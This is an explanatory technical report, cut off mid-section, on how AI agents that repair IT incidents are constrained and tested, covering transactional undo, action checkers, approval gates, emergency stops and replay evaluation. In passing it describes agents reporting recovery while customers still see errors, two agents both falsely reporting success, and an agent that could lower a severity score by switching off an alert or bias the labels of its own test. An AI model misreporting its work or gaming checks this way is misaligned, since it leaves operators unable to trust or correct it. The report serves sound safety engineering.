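# Specifying and Testing AI Agents That Resolve IT Incidents

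## How an AI agent handles an incident, and what must be shown before it is trusted

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running computer service that needs a response, such as a bank's app refusing logins or a shop's payment page returning errors. Engineers have long handled incidents by hand, with scripts for the routine parts. In the past few years, companies have begun to give some of this work to incident-resolving agents. These systems, built on language models, read monitoring data, diagnose the problem and propose or carry out a repair. Google uses one, AI Operator, on its own services, and Microsoft offers one to customers of its Azure cloud. Because an agent could break a live service while trying to repair it, an organisation needs evidence about how the agent behaves before letting it act.

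### Incidents and the people on call

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline of keeping large online services running. Engineers take shifts on call for a service, and an automatic alert pages the on-call engineer when a measurement passes a limit. The engineer then works from telemetry, the data that a running system emits. It includes metrics (numbers over time, such as the share of requests that fail), logs (lines of text that programs write as they work) and traces (records of one request's path through many programs). For familiar problems, the team may have a runbook, a written procedure for what to check and do.

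Many alerts are noise or duplicates. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists what the engineer has to work out while customers wait: whether an incident is happening, which symptoms belong together, what changed, how to remedy the problem, and whether the service has recovered. Looking for a recent change often helps. A study of one large cloud service, cited in the paper, attributed 39.5% of severe incidents to bugs in code or configuration.

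Mitigation means restoring service, whether or not anyone yet knows what went wrong. The root cause is the fault that set off the incident. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of advice for reliability engineers, recommends mitigating first. In one of its cases, from 2017, a bug made Google Home smart speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than expected, which pushed their requests over a server limit. Engineers stopped the harm to users three times, but they had to find the bug, the root cause, to prevent a recurrence.

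In another of the chapter's cases, one corrupt software image (the packaged copy of a program that servers run) prevented customers in Europe from creating new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Google criticizes the service for having no generic mitigations ready. These are actions that responders can take before they understand the fault, such as undoing a recent release or steering traffic away from a failing region. They work quickly but may disrupt other things.

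### A faulty checkout image, step by step

An online shop might run its software on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs packaged programs across many machines. Kubernetes' *Overview* explains that operators describe the state they want and the software moves the real state towards it, restarting or replacing copies that fail. Some commands only read the system's state, such as those that list running programs or fetch their logs. Others, such as a restart, change how the system runs. Administrators can enforce this distinction through permissions. For example, the Kubernetes documentation includes a sample role that lets its holder view running programs but do nothing else to them.

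At 14:00 the shop's developers deploy version 2.5 of the checkout service. Its image contains the wrong build of a payment library. The program starts and passes its health checks, so Kubernetes replaces the copies of version 2.4 one after another, and customers who press "pay" begin to see errors. A cruder mistake, such as a mistyped image name, would have done less damage. In a Kubernetes walk-through of that mistake, the new copy never starts, the rollout halts by itself, and the three old copies keep serving requests.

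At 14:06 the share of failed checkout requests passes its limit, an alert fires, and the agent starts to investigate. Metrics place the first errors at 14:02. Logs show a payment-library error only in copies of version 2.5. Traces show requests failing inside checkout before they reach the payment provider, which argues against an outage at the provider. The deployment history shows a change to checkout at 14:00 and no other changes. Agents do a lot of this reading before they try a repair. When *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on systems with deliberate faults, 60–72% of the agents' tool calls were commands that only read the state of the cluster, and the agents issued about 19 to 28 such commands before their first attempt at a repair.

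The agent now proposes a rollback to version 2.4 and attaches its evidence. It can first do a dry run, which reports what an action would change without making the change. Kubernetes offers this option for its rollback command, *kubectl rollout undo*. The dry run helps estimate the blast radius, meaning the services and users that the action could harm if it goes wrong. Depending on its permissions, the agent either waits for an engineer to approve the proposal or carries it out without approval.

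At 14:11 the agent executes the rollback, and Kubernetes starts copies of version 2.4 and retires those of 2.5. The agent then checks for recovery by confirming whether every copy is ready, the failure rate has dropped and purchases go through. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), Google's own account of its agents, describes how the company's AI Operator handles this stage. After a repair, the agent waits for a set period, then stops if the alert has cleared, or investigates again and forms a new plan if the incident persists.

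By 14:15 customers can pay, and as far as they can tell the incident is over. Someone at the shop still has to find out how the wrong library got into the image and why the tests passed. A Kubernetes rollback restores only the template that describes the containers, so it doesn't reverse a change in the number of copies or anything version 2.5 wrote to the shop's database.

### How an agent differs from a script

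A fixed script could have handled some of this. The shop might have a rule that adds copies of checkout whenever its processors are busy. Its author chose every step in advance, and a tester can check the branches one at a time. But the rule can fail in cases its author did not foresee. *ARBITER* (2026), which presents an agent-based controller for Kubernetes, includes a test in which a faulty image wastes processor time. A rule based only on load may add capacity, when the right repair is to notice the recent change and roll it back. In a variant of the test, the image is slow but does no extra processor work, so the usual trigger for adding copies is absent.

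An agent chooses its own steps. Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, a documentation page for the Azure agent, explains that the same symptom might lead to a restart in one case and added capacity in another, depending on what the agent finds and what it has stored from past incidents. As a result, there are too many possible paths for anyone to list and test.

The same agent can also behave differently on the same input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of agents on programming tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from a model's choice of words. A live service adds further variation because its traffic changes while the agent works, whereas programming tasks stay fixed.

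An agent's performance also depends on its underlying language model. Clark and colleagues ran one agent, Stratus, with two language models and kept the rest of its design the same. It repaired 78.5% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 40.4% with Kimi K2.5. The two models come from different companies, so the gap is probably wider than a routine update would produce. Still, a team that swaps the model has a different agent, even if the surrounding code is unchanged.

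### Three claims that need support

Before an agent acts on a live service, its operator needs grounds for three claims:

1. The agent restores service.
2. The agent does no further harm.
3. The agent hands over to a person when it is out of its depth.

A correct diagnosis makes repair much more likely but does not guarantee it, so a test of diagnosis alone does not show whether an agent can restore service. In tests by Clark and colleagues, agents that diagnosed the failure correctly repaired it in 68–89% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions. Agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired it in 22–62% of cases, because they matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work or kept trying actions until one worked.

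A repair that works can still cause harm. Rolling back the checkout service, for example, might also remove a security patch that shipped in the same release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this risk to grow as AI-written code speeds up change. During the Google Home incident, engineers moved traffic away from one troubled cluster, which pushed the errors into others. The risk also depends on timing, since a diversion of traffic that is low-risk on an ordinary day can be high-risk at a regional peak.

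AI Operator passes an incident to a human when it cannot identify the root cause or the incident is outside its safe operating limits. It posts its investigation so the engineer does not have to start over. The handover works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by measuring calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. An agent that reports 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

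Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous, and argue that an average success rate hides what an operator most needs to know. For example, if two agents each fail on one incident in ten, but one always fails on database incidents and the other fails at random, the operator can send the first agent's database incidents to people but has no similar fix for the second. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide a catastrophe that happens 1% of the time. They tested 15 models on two general benchmarks for agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

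An agent can satisfy one of the three claims by failing another. An agent that hands over every incident does no damage but repairs nothing, while one that acts on every alert will restore more services but also harm more of them. Evidence for all three claims must therefore come from the same agent under the same settings.

### Releasing a version and granting a permission

An operator who puts an agent into production releases two separate things, one of which is a version of the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent tests the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its tool calls. A change to either makes a new version.

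The other is a set of permissions. For the Azure agent, Microsoft's *run modes* divides these further into access rights, which determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and a run mode, which determines whether it must ask before acting. The agent can act only when both conditions are met. By default it can only read, and someone has to grant it the right to change anything. Many operators arrange such permissions as a scale of autonomy levels, from advice only to action without approval.

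The shop might run version 7 of its agent for a month with read access alone, and then allow that same version to roll back checkout without asking. The software has not changed, but a wrong diagnosis that used to waste an engineer's time can now take down the payment page. Before widening permissions, the shop therefore needs evidence about what happens when the agent is wrong. Replacing the model while keeping the permissions calls for different evidence, because version 8 starts work with permissions that the shop granted because of version 7's record. Teams run regression tests to check that a new version still handles the tasks the old one handled, and Anthropic advises that the pass rate on these should be close to 100%.

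### Measures and graders

A test of an agent consists of tasks, each of which might be one recorded or staged incident. A trial is a single attempt at a task, and a grader is the check that decides whether the attempt counts as correct. Anthropic separates a trial's transcript from its outcome, which is the final state of the system. For example, an agent may write that checkout has recovered while customers are still getting errors, and only a check of the outcome will catch this.

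The success rate is the share of trials that succeed. Since agents vary from run to run, a single trial per task gives a poor estimate, and even a good estimate can mislead. An agent with a success rate of 75% has a chance of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row, if the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. Benchmarks for programming agents sometimes report this higher figure, which suits work where a failed attempt does no harm, but on a live service failed attempts affect customers. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

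Precision and recall measure how well an agent decides when to act and when to hold back. Suppose 40 of the shop's last 100 incidents needed a rollback, and the agent proposed one in 30 incidents and was right in 27. Its precision, the share of its proposals that were right, is 27/30, or 90%. Its recall, the share of needed rollbacks that it proposed, is 27/40, or 67.5%. Low precision matters more once the agent can act alone, because the agent then takes wrong actions on a live system, whereas low recall leaves more work for people.

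Mean time to mitigate (MTTM) measures speed as the average time taken to restore service. In the checkout example, restoring service took nine minutes from the alert and thirteen from the first errors, so two companies' figures are comparable only if both measure from the same event.

All of these numbers depend on the grader, which may be a program, a person or a model judge (a second language model that marks the answer). Google grades final actions with a strict program. Papapanagiotou and colleagues count a mitigation as correct only if it matches the reference answer down to the exact program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll back gets no credit. Strict matching suits commands better than explanations. Clark and colleagues found that agents' correct diagnoses were often marked wrong because their wording differed from the expected label. They switched to a model judge with a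 checklist of nine yes-or-no questions, which agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100 diagnoses. Two other models using the same checklist agreed 85% and 88% of the time, so the choice of judge can move a score by several points.

Test suites also differ in when they count a service as restored. ITBench counts an incident as mitigated once the alert clears. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a later suite in which agents repair live applications, contrasts this with its own method, which checks the repair while traffic keeps running or after the affected service restarts. A repair that clears the alert but breaks at the next restart would pass in ITBench and could fail in Incident-Arena.

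The evidence about incident-resolving agents comes in seven kinds:

- written rules for the agent's actions, and proofs of what those rules exclude;
- replay, in which an agent works on the recorded telemetry of past incidents;
- fault injection, in which testers deliberately break a test system and watch the agent respond;
- safety tests of repairs, which look for side effects and relapses;
- staged trials in production, at first with the agent's proposals recorded and not carried out;
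- operators' own reports on agents in daily use;
- accounts of outages that agents, and the automation before them, have caused.

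## Written rules for the agent's actions, and what can be proved from them

An operator can limit an agent by writing rules for what it may do and having ordinary software, with no language model, check each action against them. The simplest rules list the permitted actions and the conditions for taking them. More ambitious rules constrain the agent's whole course of action, for example by requiring that it never leave the service worse than it found it. Researchers can try to prove that an agent obeys such a rule, but the proof holds only if its assumptions about the live service are true.

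### Lists of permitted actions

*ARBITER*, the Kubernetes controller, limits its agent to four actions. The agent can add one copy of a program, change a program's processor allowance by a small amount, evict one copy from its machine so that Kubernetes places it elsewhere, or roll back a recent image. It fills in a form that names the action, the target, the preconditions, the expected effect and the condition for reversing the action.

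Ordinary code then checks the form. It rejects actions outside the list, targets the operator has put off limits, and requests above the caps. Just before execution, it checks the current state of the cluster: whether the team has quota left for more capacity, whether an eviction would leave too few copies running, how many other repairs are in progress, and whether a maintenance window is open. If the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold, a person must approve the proposal.

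In a replay of 78 proposals from language models, the checker allowed 77 and denied one, which would have added three extra copies when the limit was one. The checker enforced the limits, but it does not assess whether an action is the right one. For example, adding one more copy of the faulty checkout image would pass every check. ARBITER records the earlier state and monitors for problems afterward for only two of its four allowed actions: adding a copy and changing the processor allowance. The other two, evictions and rollbacks, have no automatic reversal. Every action in the experiments required approval, which the test software gave to any plan that passed the checks.

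Blocking bad actions one at a time may also leave the agent unable to finish its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for constraining agents, cites tests in which a checker intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. A rule for repairs must therefore cover the result of a whole sequence of actions.

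### Transactional no-regression

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) proposed such a rule, called transactional no-regression, in *STRATUS* and built an agent system, Stratus, around it. Clark and colleagues later ran the same system with two language models. The rule borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect either as a whole or not at all.

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The mitigation agent can change the system, and the undo agent reverses those changes when a repair fails. To decide whether a repair has failed, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. For a state *s* of the system, the severity score is

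µ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |*L*| the capacity lost, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights must be positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. If an operator chose weights of 1, 5 and 3, a state with four alerts, one broken agreement and one unhealthy machine would have a severity of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

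The rule rests on three assumptions:

1. **One writer at a time.** Only one agent that can change the system runs at any moment, and it has exclusive access.
2. **Faithful undo.** Undoing a transaction restores exactly the state recorded at its start.
3. **Bounded length.** A transaction contains at most *K* commands, including those that only read.

Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20 after trying different step limits on test problems. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 0% at three steps to about 54% at ten, and the agents they tested gained little beyond 15. They therefore chose the limit for its effect on repairs and did not measure how much harm a transaction of that length could do.

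Each transaction starts with a checkpoint, a record of the current state. The mitigation agent then runs its commands in order, and STRATUS compares the severity at the end with the severity at the checkpoint. If the system has not crashed and the severity is no higher than before, the transaction commits, which means the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

From this, Chen and colleagues prove the lemma that every state visible outside a transaction has a severity of at most *b*, where *b* is the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. They prove it by induction, showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

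At the start, the severity is *b*, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds for the current visible state. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If a transaction commits, the new severity is no higher than the old one, which was at most *b*. If a transaction aborts, faithful undo restores the old state, whose severity was at most *b*. The claim therefore holds after any number of steps. The one-writer assumption ensures that no other agent changes the system between the checkpoint and the decision. The proof does not use the limit *K*, which is there to restrict how long the mitigation agent has exclusive access and how complicated a transaction can become.

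The paper works through several repairs, including these three:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Install a faulty image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

To move programs off a machine, the agent stops Kubernetes from placing new work there, evicts the running copies and starts copies elsewhere. Severity rises to 18 before ending at 9. A rule against any increase would have stopped this repair halfway, when the service was at its worst. In the last example, the agent shuts the service down, applies a bad image and starts three copies. Severity doubles from 15 to 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15.

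Before a command changes an object, STRATUS saves the object's state on a stack. The undo agent works back through the stack, starting with the latest change. Kubernetes suits this method because restoring an old description of the desired state makes the software move back towards that state. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

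Other rules keep the commands simple enough to check. The agent cannot delete a namespace (a whole section of a cluster), open an interactive session or chain commands. Chen and colleagues found that, without these rules, about 10% of the commands their agent issued would have made it hang.

### What undo adds in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks of deliberately broken cloud applications. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%), while the best other agent solved 46.2%. In ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for the comparison agent. STRATUS was slower because of its extra attempts, averaging 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem compared with 223 for its closest rival.

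They then removed parts of STRATUS to see which ones mattered. With a single attempt at each problem, it solved only 2 of the 13 on AIOpsLab. With retries but no undo, so that each new attempt started from the state the last one left, it solved 3. With both retries and undo, it solved 9. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs make a system progressively harder to repair. Thirteen problems is a small test, but the difference between 3 and 9 is large.

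On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo. Chen and colleagues traced this to the benchmark. In eight of the problems, the injected fault disappeared when the affected program restarted, so the agent could clear the alert by restarting programs one after another. They warn that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration. ITBench requires only a cleared alert to pass, so any lasting damage from failed attempts would not have lowered the score.

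Both experiments measured how many repairs succeeded. Their results are evidence that undo helps repair more failures, but the claim that the agent leaves the service no worse still depends on the proof.

### Where the guarantee stops

The lemma covers states visible "outside a transaction", which means visible to the other agents. But customers use the service throughout the transaction, and in the faulty-image example they experience severities of 24 and 30 before the undo. The lemma does not limit how severe these intermediate states can be, so even a complete crash satisfies it if the undo then works. The 20-command limit does not restrict how long they last, because one command can take a second or several minutes. STRATUS also allows up to nine retries, so customers could go through ten bad episodes in one incident.

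Chen and colleagues defend the design by arguing that checking a series of short stages is safer than hoping one long plan is perfect. This is a good argument for short transactions. The shop could set a much lower limit for its payment page, where the usual repair is a single rollback, and accept that the agent will solve fewer of the harder incidents.

The proof also assumes that the system does not change while agents read its state. In a live service, memory leaks grow and evening traffic arrives, so severity can climb above *b* before the agent has changed anything. Such changes can also lead STRATUS to make the wrong commit decision, either undoing a good repair because traffic rose during it or keeping a useless one because traffic fell.

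#### Changes that cannot be taken back

Faithful undo is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Restoring checkout's old configuration does not bring back the purchases that failed in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still hard in practice, especially for data inside applications and effects on outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. They reply that many cloud applications come with software that can restore a recorded state, and that better guardrails could catch more of the dangerous commands.

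An agent can reverse some operations only if it has prepared beforehand. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires each tool to save the information needed to undo a change before making it. For example, a tool that deletes a database must first copy the database's structure and contents. No preparation can make sending an email or a payment reversible, so the system holds such actions back until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

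*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also sorts actions by whether they can be reversed. It carries out reversible actions at once and releases irreversible ones only when the whole transaction commits. In one test it held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. In another, on customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for a simpler method that restores a saved state and replays the work. The main advantage of Atomix is therefore that it holds back irreversible actions, which works only if someone has labelled those actions correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues also concede that outsiders can see reversible changes before the transaction commits.

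Actions can often be only partly reversed. For example, a hotel may refund a booking but keep a fee. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so that the person approving the action can inspect them. Outside systems limit what any of these methods can do. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that an agent that mistakenly rents virtual machines or triggers a payment has few ways to undo it, and proposes that outside services accept changes provisionally until the agent confirms them.

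An agent can also lose track of what it has done. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common network fault in which a change succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. Its main experiment used two small open models on 12 workflows, including payments and database changes. Without the fault, the agents completed 84% of runs. When an agent could do the task normally, it recovered from the fault only 47% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the change in 53% of trials.

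The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Keys prevented all duplicates in the three workflows whose systems supported them, but reduced the overall rate only to 45%, because most of the other systems did not support keys. Repeating a command such as "run version 2.4" is harmless, so this fault would not harm a checkout rollback, but repeating a command that adds a record or charges a card might duplicate the record or the charge.

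#### Other people and programs

STRATUS's lock keeps its own agents from writing at the same time, but it doesn't block changes made by an engineer at a terminal, the shop's release software or a rule that adds copies of a service when processors are busy. If an engineer changes checkout's settings during a transaction that later aborts, the undo could erase the engineer's change along with the agent's. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that STRATUS does not handle simultaneous writers.

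Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure involving two agents on a real Kubernetes cluster. One agent had to repair three services that were running the wrong image. The other was preparing a canary release, a trial copy of one of those services that would later take a small share of traffic. The release agent read the service's image before the repair and built the canary from it. The repair agent had listed the faulty services before the canary existed, so it did not repair the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary contained the wrong image, which would have gone unnoticed until customers' requests reached it. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule that only kept their changes apart would not have prevented the failure.

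Locking everything that an agent reads would prevent this, but agents read widely and think for minutes at a time, so they would hold many locks for long periods. On ten tasks with such conflicts, ordinary database locks removed nearly all the benefit of running agents in parallel and caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents blocked one another. Lyu and colleagues' system instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and lets the agent correct the affected steps. It passed all ten tasks and ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after another. The system depends on every agent using the same software layer and judging the notices correctly. One model misjudged them in about 5% of trials. The system also doesn't cover changes that an engineer makes directly to the cluster.

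#### Damage without an alert

The bad canary also shows a weakness in the severity score. It set off no alert, broke no agreement and made no machine unhealthy, so µ would not have changed and a transaction that created it would have committed. Chen and colleagues recognise that side effects can go undetected if they raise no alert. The score can also fall when the situation gets worse. If each alert has a weight of 1, replacing five minor warnings with one alert about lost orders lowers the severity from 5 to 1. An agent could also lower the score by switching off an alert.

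STRATUS reduces this risk by checking alerts, sending test requests, and checking the health of the programs before it declares a repair finished. In one AIOpsLab problem, every program appeared healthy while 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS kept working, found that a service was running the wrong program file, and fixed it. However, test requests catch only failures in the functions they exercise, so they would miss a slow memory leak or a missing security patch.

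Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) note in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* that a service can look healthy after an agent has acted on old data, applied only half of a change or fallen back to a mode that skips a policy check. Their design therefore requires each change to leave a record of the policy in force, the age of the data behind the decision, the authorisation and the effect. A missing record itself counts as a fault. The paper presents a plan for validating the design, so its value in practice is an open question.

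### Google's actuation layer

STRATUS decides whether to keep a change after making it, while Google relies more on checks beforehand. Google's AI Operator cannot run repair scripts directly on production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a separate system, Actus, that receives the agent's requests and carries out those that pass its checks.

Actus gives the agent a filtered list of repair tools, such as draining traffic from a site or adding capacity. When the agent requests one, Actus fills in the details and produces a concrete plan. Several checks follow before anything changes:

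- A dry run is mandatory, and every tool that agents use must support one.
- A justification check confirms that the action concerns an open incident.
- A concurrency check looks for other actions in progress.
- A capacity check, for a traffic drain, confirms that enough capacity is available.
- Rate limits restrict how many actions can happen in a given time across the whole system.

If Actus finds a raised risk score or an abnormal state in production, it downgrades a request to act without approval and asks an engineer to approve it. After an action, it monitors whether the repair worked. Engineers can also use an emergency stop, the "Red Button", to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw all agents' permission to act alone.

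Each agent has its own identity, separate from the accounts of the engineers who built it, and gets access only when needed. If an agent used an engineer's standing access, one bad instruction could cause a widespread outage. Separate identities also let Google trace every change to the agent that made it.

The capacity check applies equally to people and agents, and guards against the kind of mistake that spread the errors in the Google Home incident. Together with the concurrency check, it covers part of what STRATUS doesn't address, at least for engineers who use the same tools as the agents. Google offers no counterpart to the lemma. Its paper bases the case for the checks on their design and gives no figures for how many harmful actions they have stopped.

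A dry run can reveal a mistyped command or the wrong target, but it cannot show whether the restarted copies would handle real customer traffic, because it does not restart any programs or move any traffic.

### Estimating the blast radius

A simulation can fill some of that gap. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that tries each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the application, using the last five minutes of telemetry. For an action *a*, it estimates the blast radius as

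*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s*|*a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three links of the target. The weight *w*(*s*) reflects how much traffic the service handles, and *p*(*s*|*a*) is the fraction of a simulated minute the service spends degraded, with much slower responses or many more errors than before. A service degraded for half the minute adds more to the total than one degraded throughout if it handles more than twice as much traffic.

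GuardedAct then combines this estimate with a score *r* for how easily people can reverse that type of action:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) · (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident. An action runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6; otherwise, a person decides whether to run it. For a restart, *r* is 0.10. If the restart has the largest blast radius, its confidence is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, and a person decides. If its blast radius is 40% of the largest, its confidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and it runs automatically.

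The formula can let harmful actions pass. Because *B* can never exceed *B*max, the confidence can never fall below *r*. A configuration rollback has an *r* of 0.90, so it always passes, no matter how many services it damages in the simulation. An action can also pass merely because the alternatives are worse.

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into one test application, 100 times each. When a language model's repairs ran unchecked, they damaged 25.6% of previously healthy services. Limiting the model to five types of action reduced this to 14.2%, and the full system reduced it to 5.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from limiting the actions. The full system sent 35% of actions to people and added about eight seconds to a repair. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but people had to review 80% of actions, and the recovery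 rate fell from 94% to 65%. These figures come from a single application, and the simulation can miss harm that spreads through unrecorded dependencies.

### Transactions and isolation on a network

Most of these systems combine several protections, which makes it hard to tell which of them prevents harm. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an agent to act on the same emulated network, which many customers' services shared. In one condition, the agent typed raw commands on each device. In another, it stated the service it wanted in a fixed format, and a transaction layer applied the change, tested it and rolled it back if it failed. The language model and its budget stayed the same.

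The task was to add, move and remove connections for a customer with 25 sites. The agent failed in all six runs with raw commands, using its full allowance of 40 steps each time, but succeeded in all six with the transaction layer and needed only three steps. On a simpler task with injected network faults, it scored 0 of 4 with raw commands and 4 of 4 with the transaction layer. Bracciale and colleagues caution that the transaction layer also had a control channel that the faults did not affect, so transactions alone may not explain the second result.

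No run in any condition damaged another customer's service. The agents that failed gave up without breaking anything else, and the network kept each customer's routes in separate tables, so a mistake in one could not spread to another. Transactions helped the agent finish its work, but Bracciale and colleagues credit the network's isolation with containing the harm. They also tested a list of forbidden commands, but there was no damage for it to prevent.

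The runs are too few to show that damage is rare. By a standard rule of thumb, 20 runs without damage are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/20, or 15%. Bracciale and colleagues estimate that showing a rate below 1% would take a few hundred runs. They expect forbidden-command lists and transactions to matter more where services share something that isolation does not cover, such as firewall rules. The shop has the same kind of weak point if checkout and its other services write to one database.

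## Replaying past incidents

An operator can replay its own recorded incidents to start testing whether an agent finds the right cause and chooses the right repair, which written rules restricting the agent's actions do not show. The operator compares the agent's answers with what engineers eventually established. The agent cannot damage anything because it works only on a recording.

### Building a replay test

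To turn its checkout failure into a test, the shop would need the telemetry that an engineer could have seen when the alert fired at 14:06, including data from unrelated services. The recording must leave out anything people wrote later, such as a chat message saying that the rollback had worked. The shop would also need a label with the true cause (the wrong payment library in version 2.5) and the correct action (a rollback to version 2.4). The team would then run the agent on the recording several times, because its answers vary, and compare the grades with those of the agent's previous version.

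The team should make that comparison incident by incident. If version 7 solves 150 of 200 recorded incidents and version 8 solves 154, the new version may have solved 14 that version 7 missed and failed on 10 that version 7 solved. The overall score doesn't show those 10 failures, which might all involve the payment page.

The simplest way to preserve the telemetry is to record what an agent looked at. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, the head of the incident-response company ilert says the company records every tool call its agent makes in a live investigation, along with the output, and replays the recording to try a new model. If the new model makes a tool call the old one never made, the recording won't contain the output. A broader snapshot, not limited to what one agent requested, reduces this problem but takes more work to build.

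Grading a diagnosis is harder than grading a command. The company incident.io, which also sells an investigating agent, asks where responders would have ended up if they had acted on the diagnosis. Its documentation page *measuring accuracy* sets out four grades, shown here with examples from the checkout failure:

| Grade | Effect of acting on the diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Responders look in the wrong place | The payment provider is down |
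| 35% | Right place, wrong work | Checkout is overloaded and needs more copies |
| 65% | Responders reach the fix after one more step | Checkout's payment library is failing, for unknown reasons |
| 100% | Responders go straight to the fix | Version 2.5 contains the wrong payment library |

The company also measures whether the agent could reach the evidence it needed. If the cause appeared only in a database log that the agent couldn't access, a better model would not have helped.

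Yildiz's team is also trying a cheaper grader, which converts the expected report and the new one into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in diagnosis, warns that such similarity scores can hide partly wrong answers. For example, a report that recommends version 2.3 of checkout would score as almost identical to one that recommends version 2.4.

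### Datadog's evaluation platform

Datadog sells monitoring software and an agent, Bits Investigation, that diagnoses incidents for its customers. Early in development, the team added a feature that took the name of the affected service from the alert rule and gave it to the agent at the start. Barton reports in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that the feature helped in the handful of cases the team tried, but also brought in many irrelevant signals that confused the agent in other kinds of investigation. No test failed, and the team discovered the harm only when it saw the agent missing the causes of incidents across the company.

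Datadog had tried testing each of the agent's tools separately, but this missed many failures that came from how the agent combined their outputs. Shan and Ratchford's *How we built an AI SRE agent* gives an example from an early version. Messages were piling up in Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, because it had become slow to record which ones a program had processed. One of the agent's 12 tool calls found this delay, but others returned alarming errors from a different service, and the agent's summary named the wrong cause.

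The team had also tried re-running live investigations. This gave no overall score, the systems changed between runs, and nobody could repeat an investigation after its telemetry expired.

Datadog built a platform for replaying past incidents. Each test case combines the true root cause, which the agent never sees, with a "world snapshot" of the signals available at the time. The snapshot preserves the queries the agent would need, such as where to find memory metrics or deployment events, and the relationships among the signals, but not all the raw data.

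Engineers first wrote cases by hand from Datadog's own alerts, which took too many hours. The company then began building cases from customers' feedback on investigations and collected them about ten times as fast. Bits now does much of this work. If a customer writes "it was slow", Bits identifies which service had slowed down and proposes a chain of causes from the alert back to the fault. The time people spent validating each case fell by more than 95% in a week. Each case gets confidence scores, and people review the cases that score below a threshold.

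Letting the agent help write the labels used to test it is risky. If Bits tends to stop at the first plausible cause, it may also record that cause in the labels, and then pass its own test. Datadog ran several studies comparing the generated causes with human judgments, but Barton gives no agreement rates. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google are stricter about a similar problem in software development. They require the agent that writes code to be isolated from the one that writes its tests, so that the two do not share a bias.

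How far the label traces the cause also matters. Shan and Ratchford describe an incident in which programs kept crashing because they ran out of memory. An early version of Bits reported that as the cause, while a later version found that unusually large messages had used up the memory. If the label had been only "out of memory", both versions would have received full marks.

#### Why snapshots need irrelevant data

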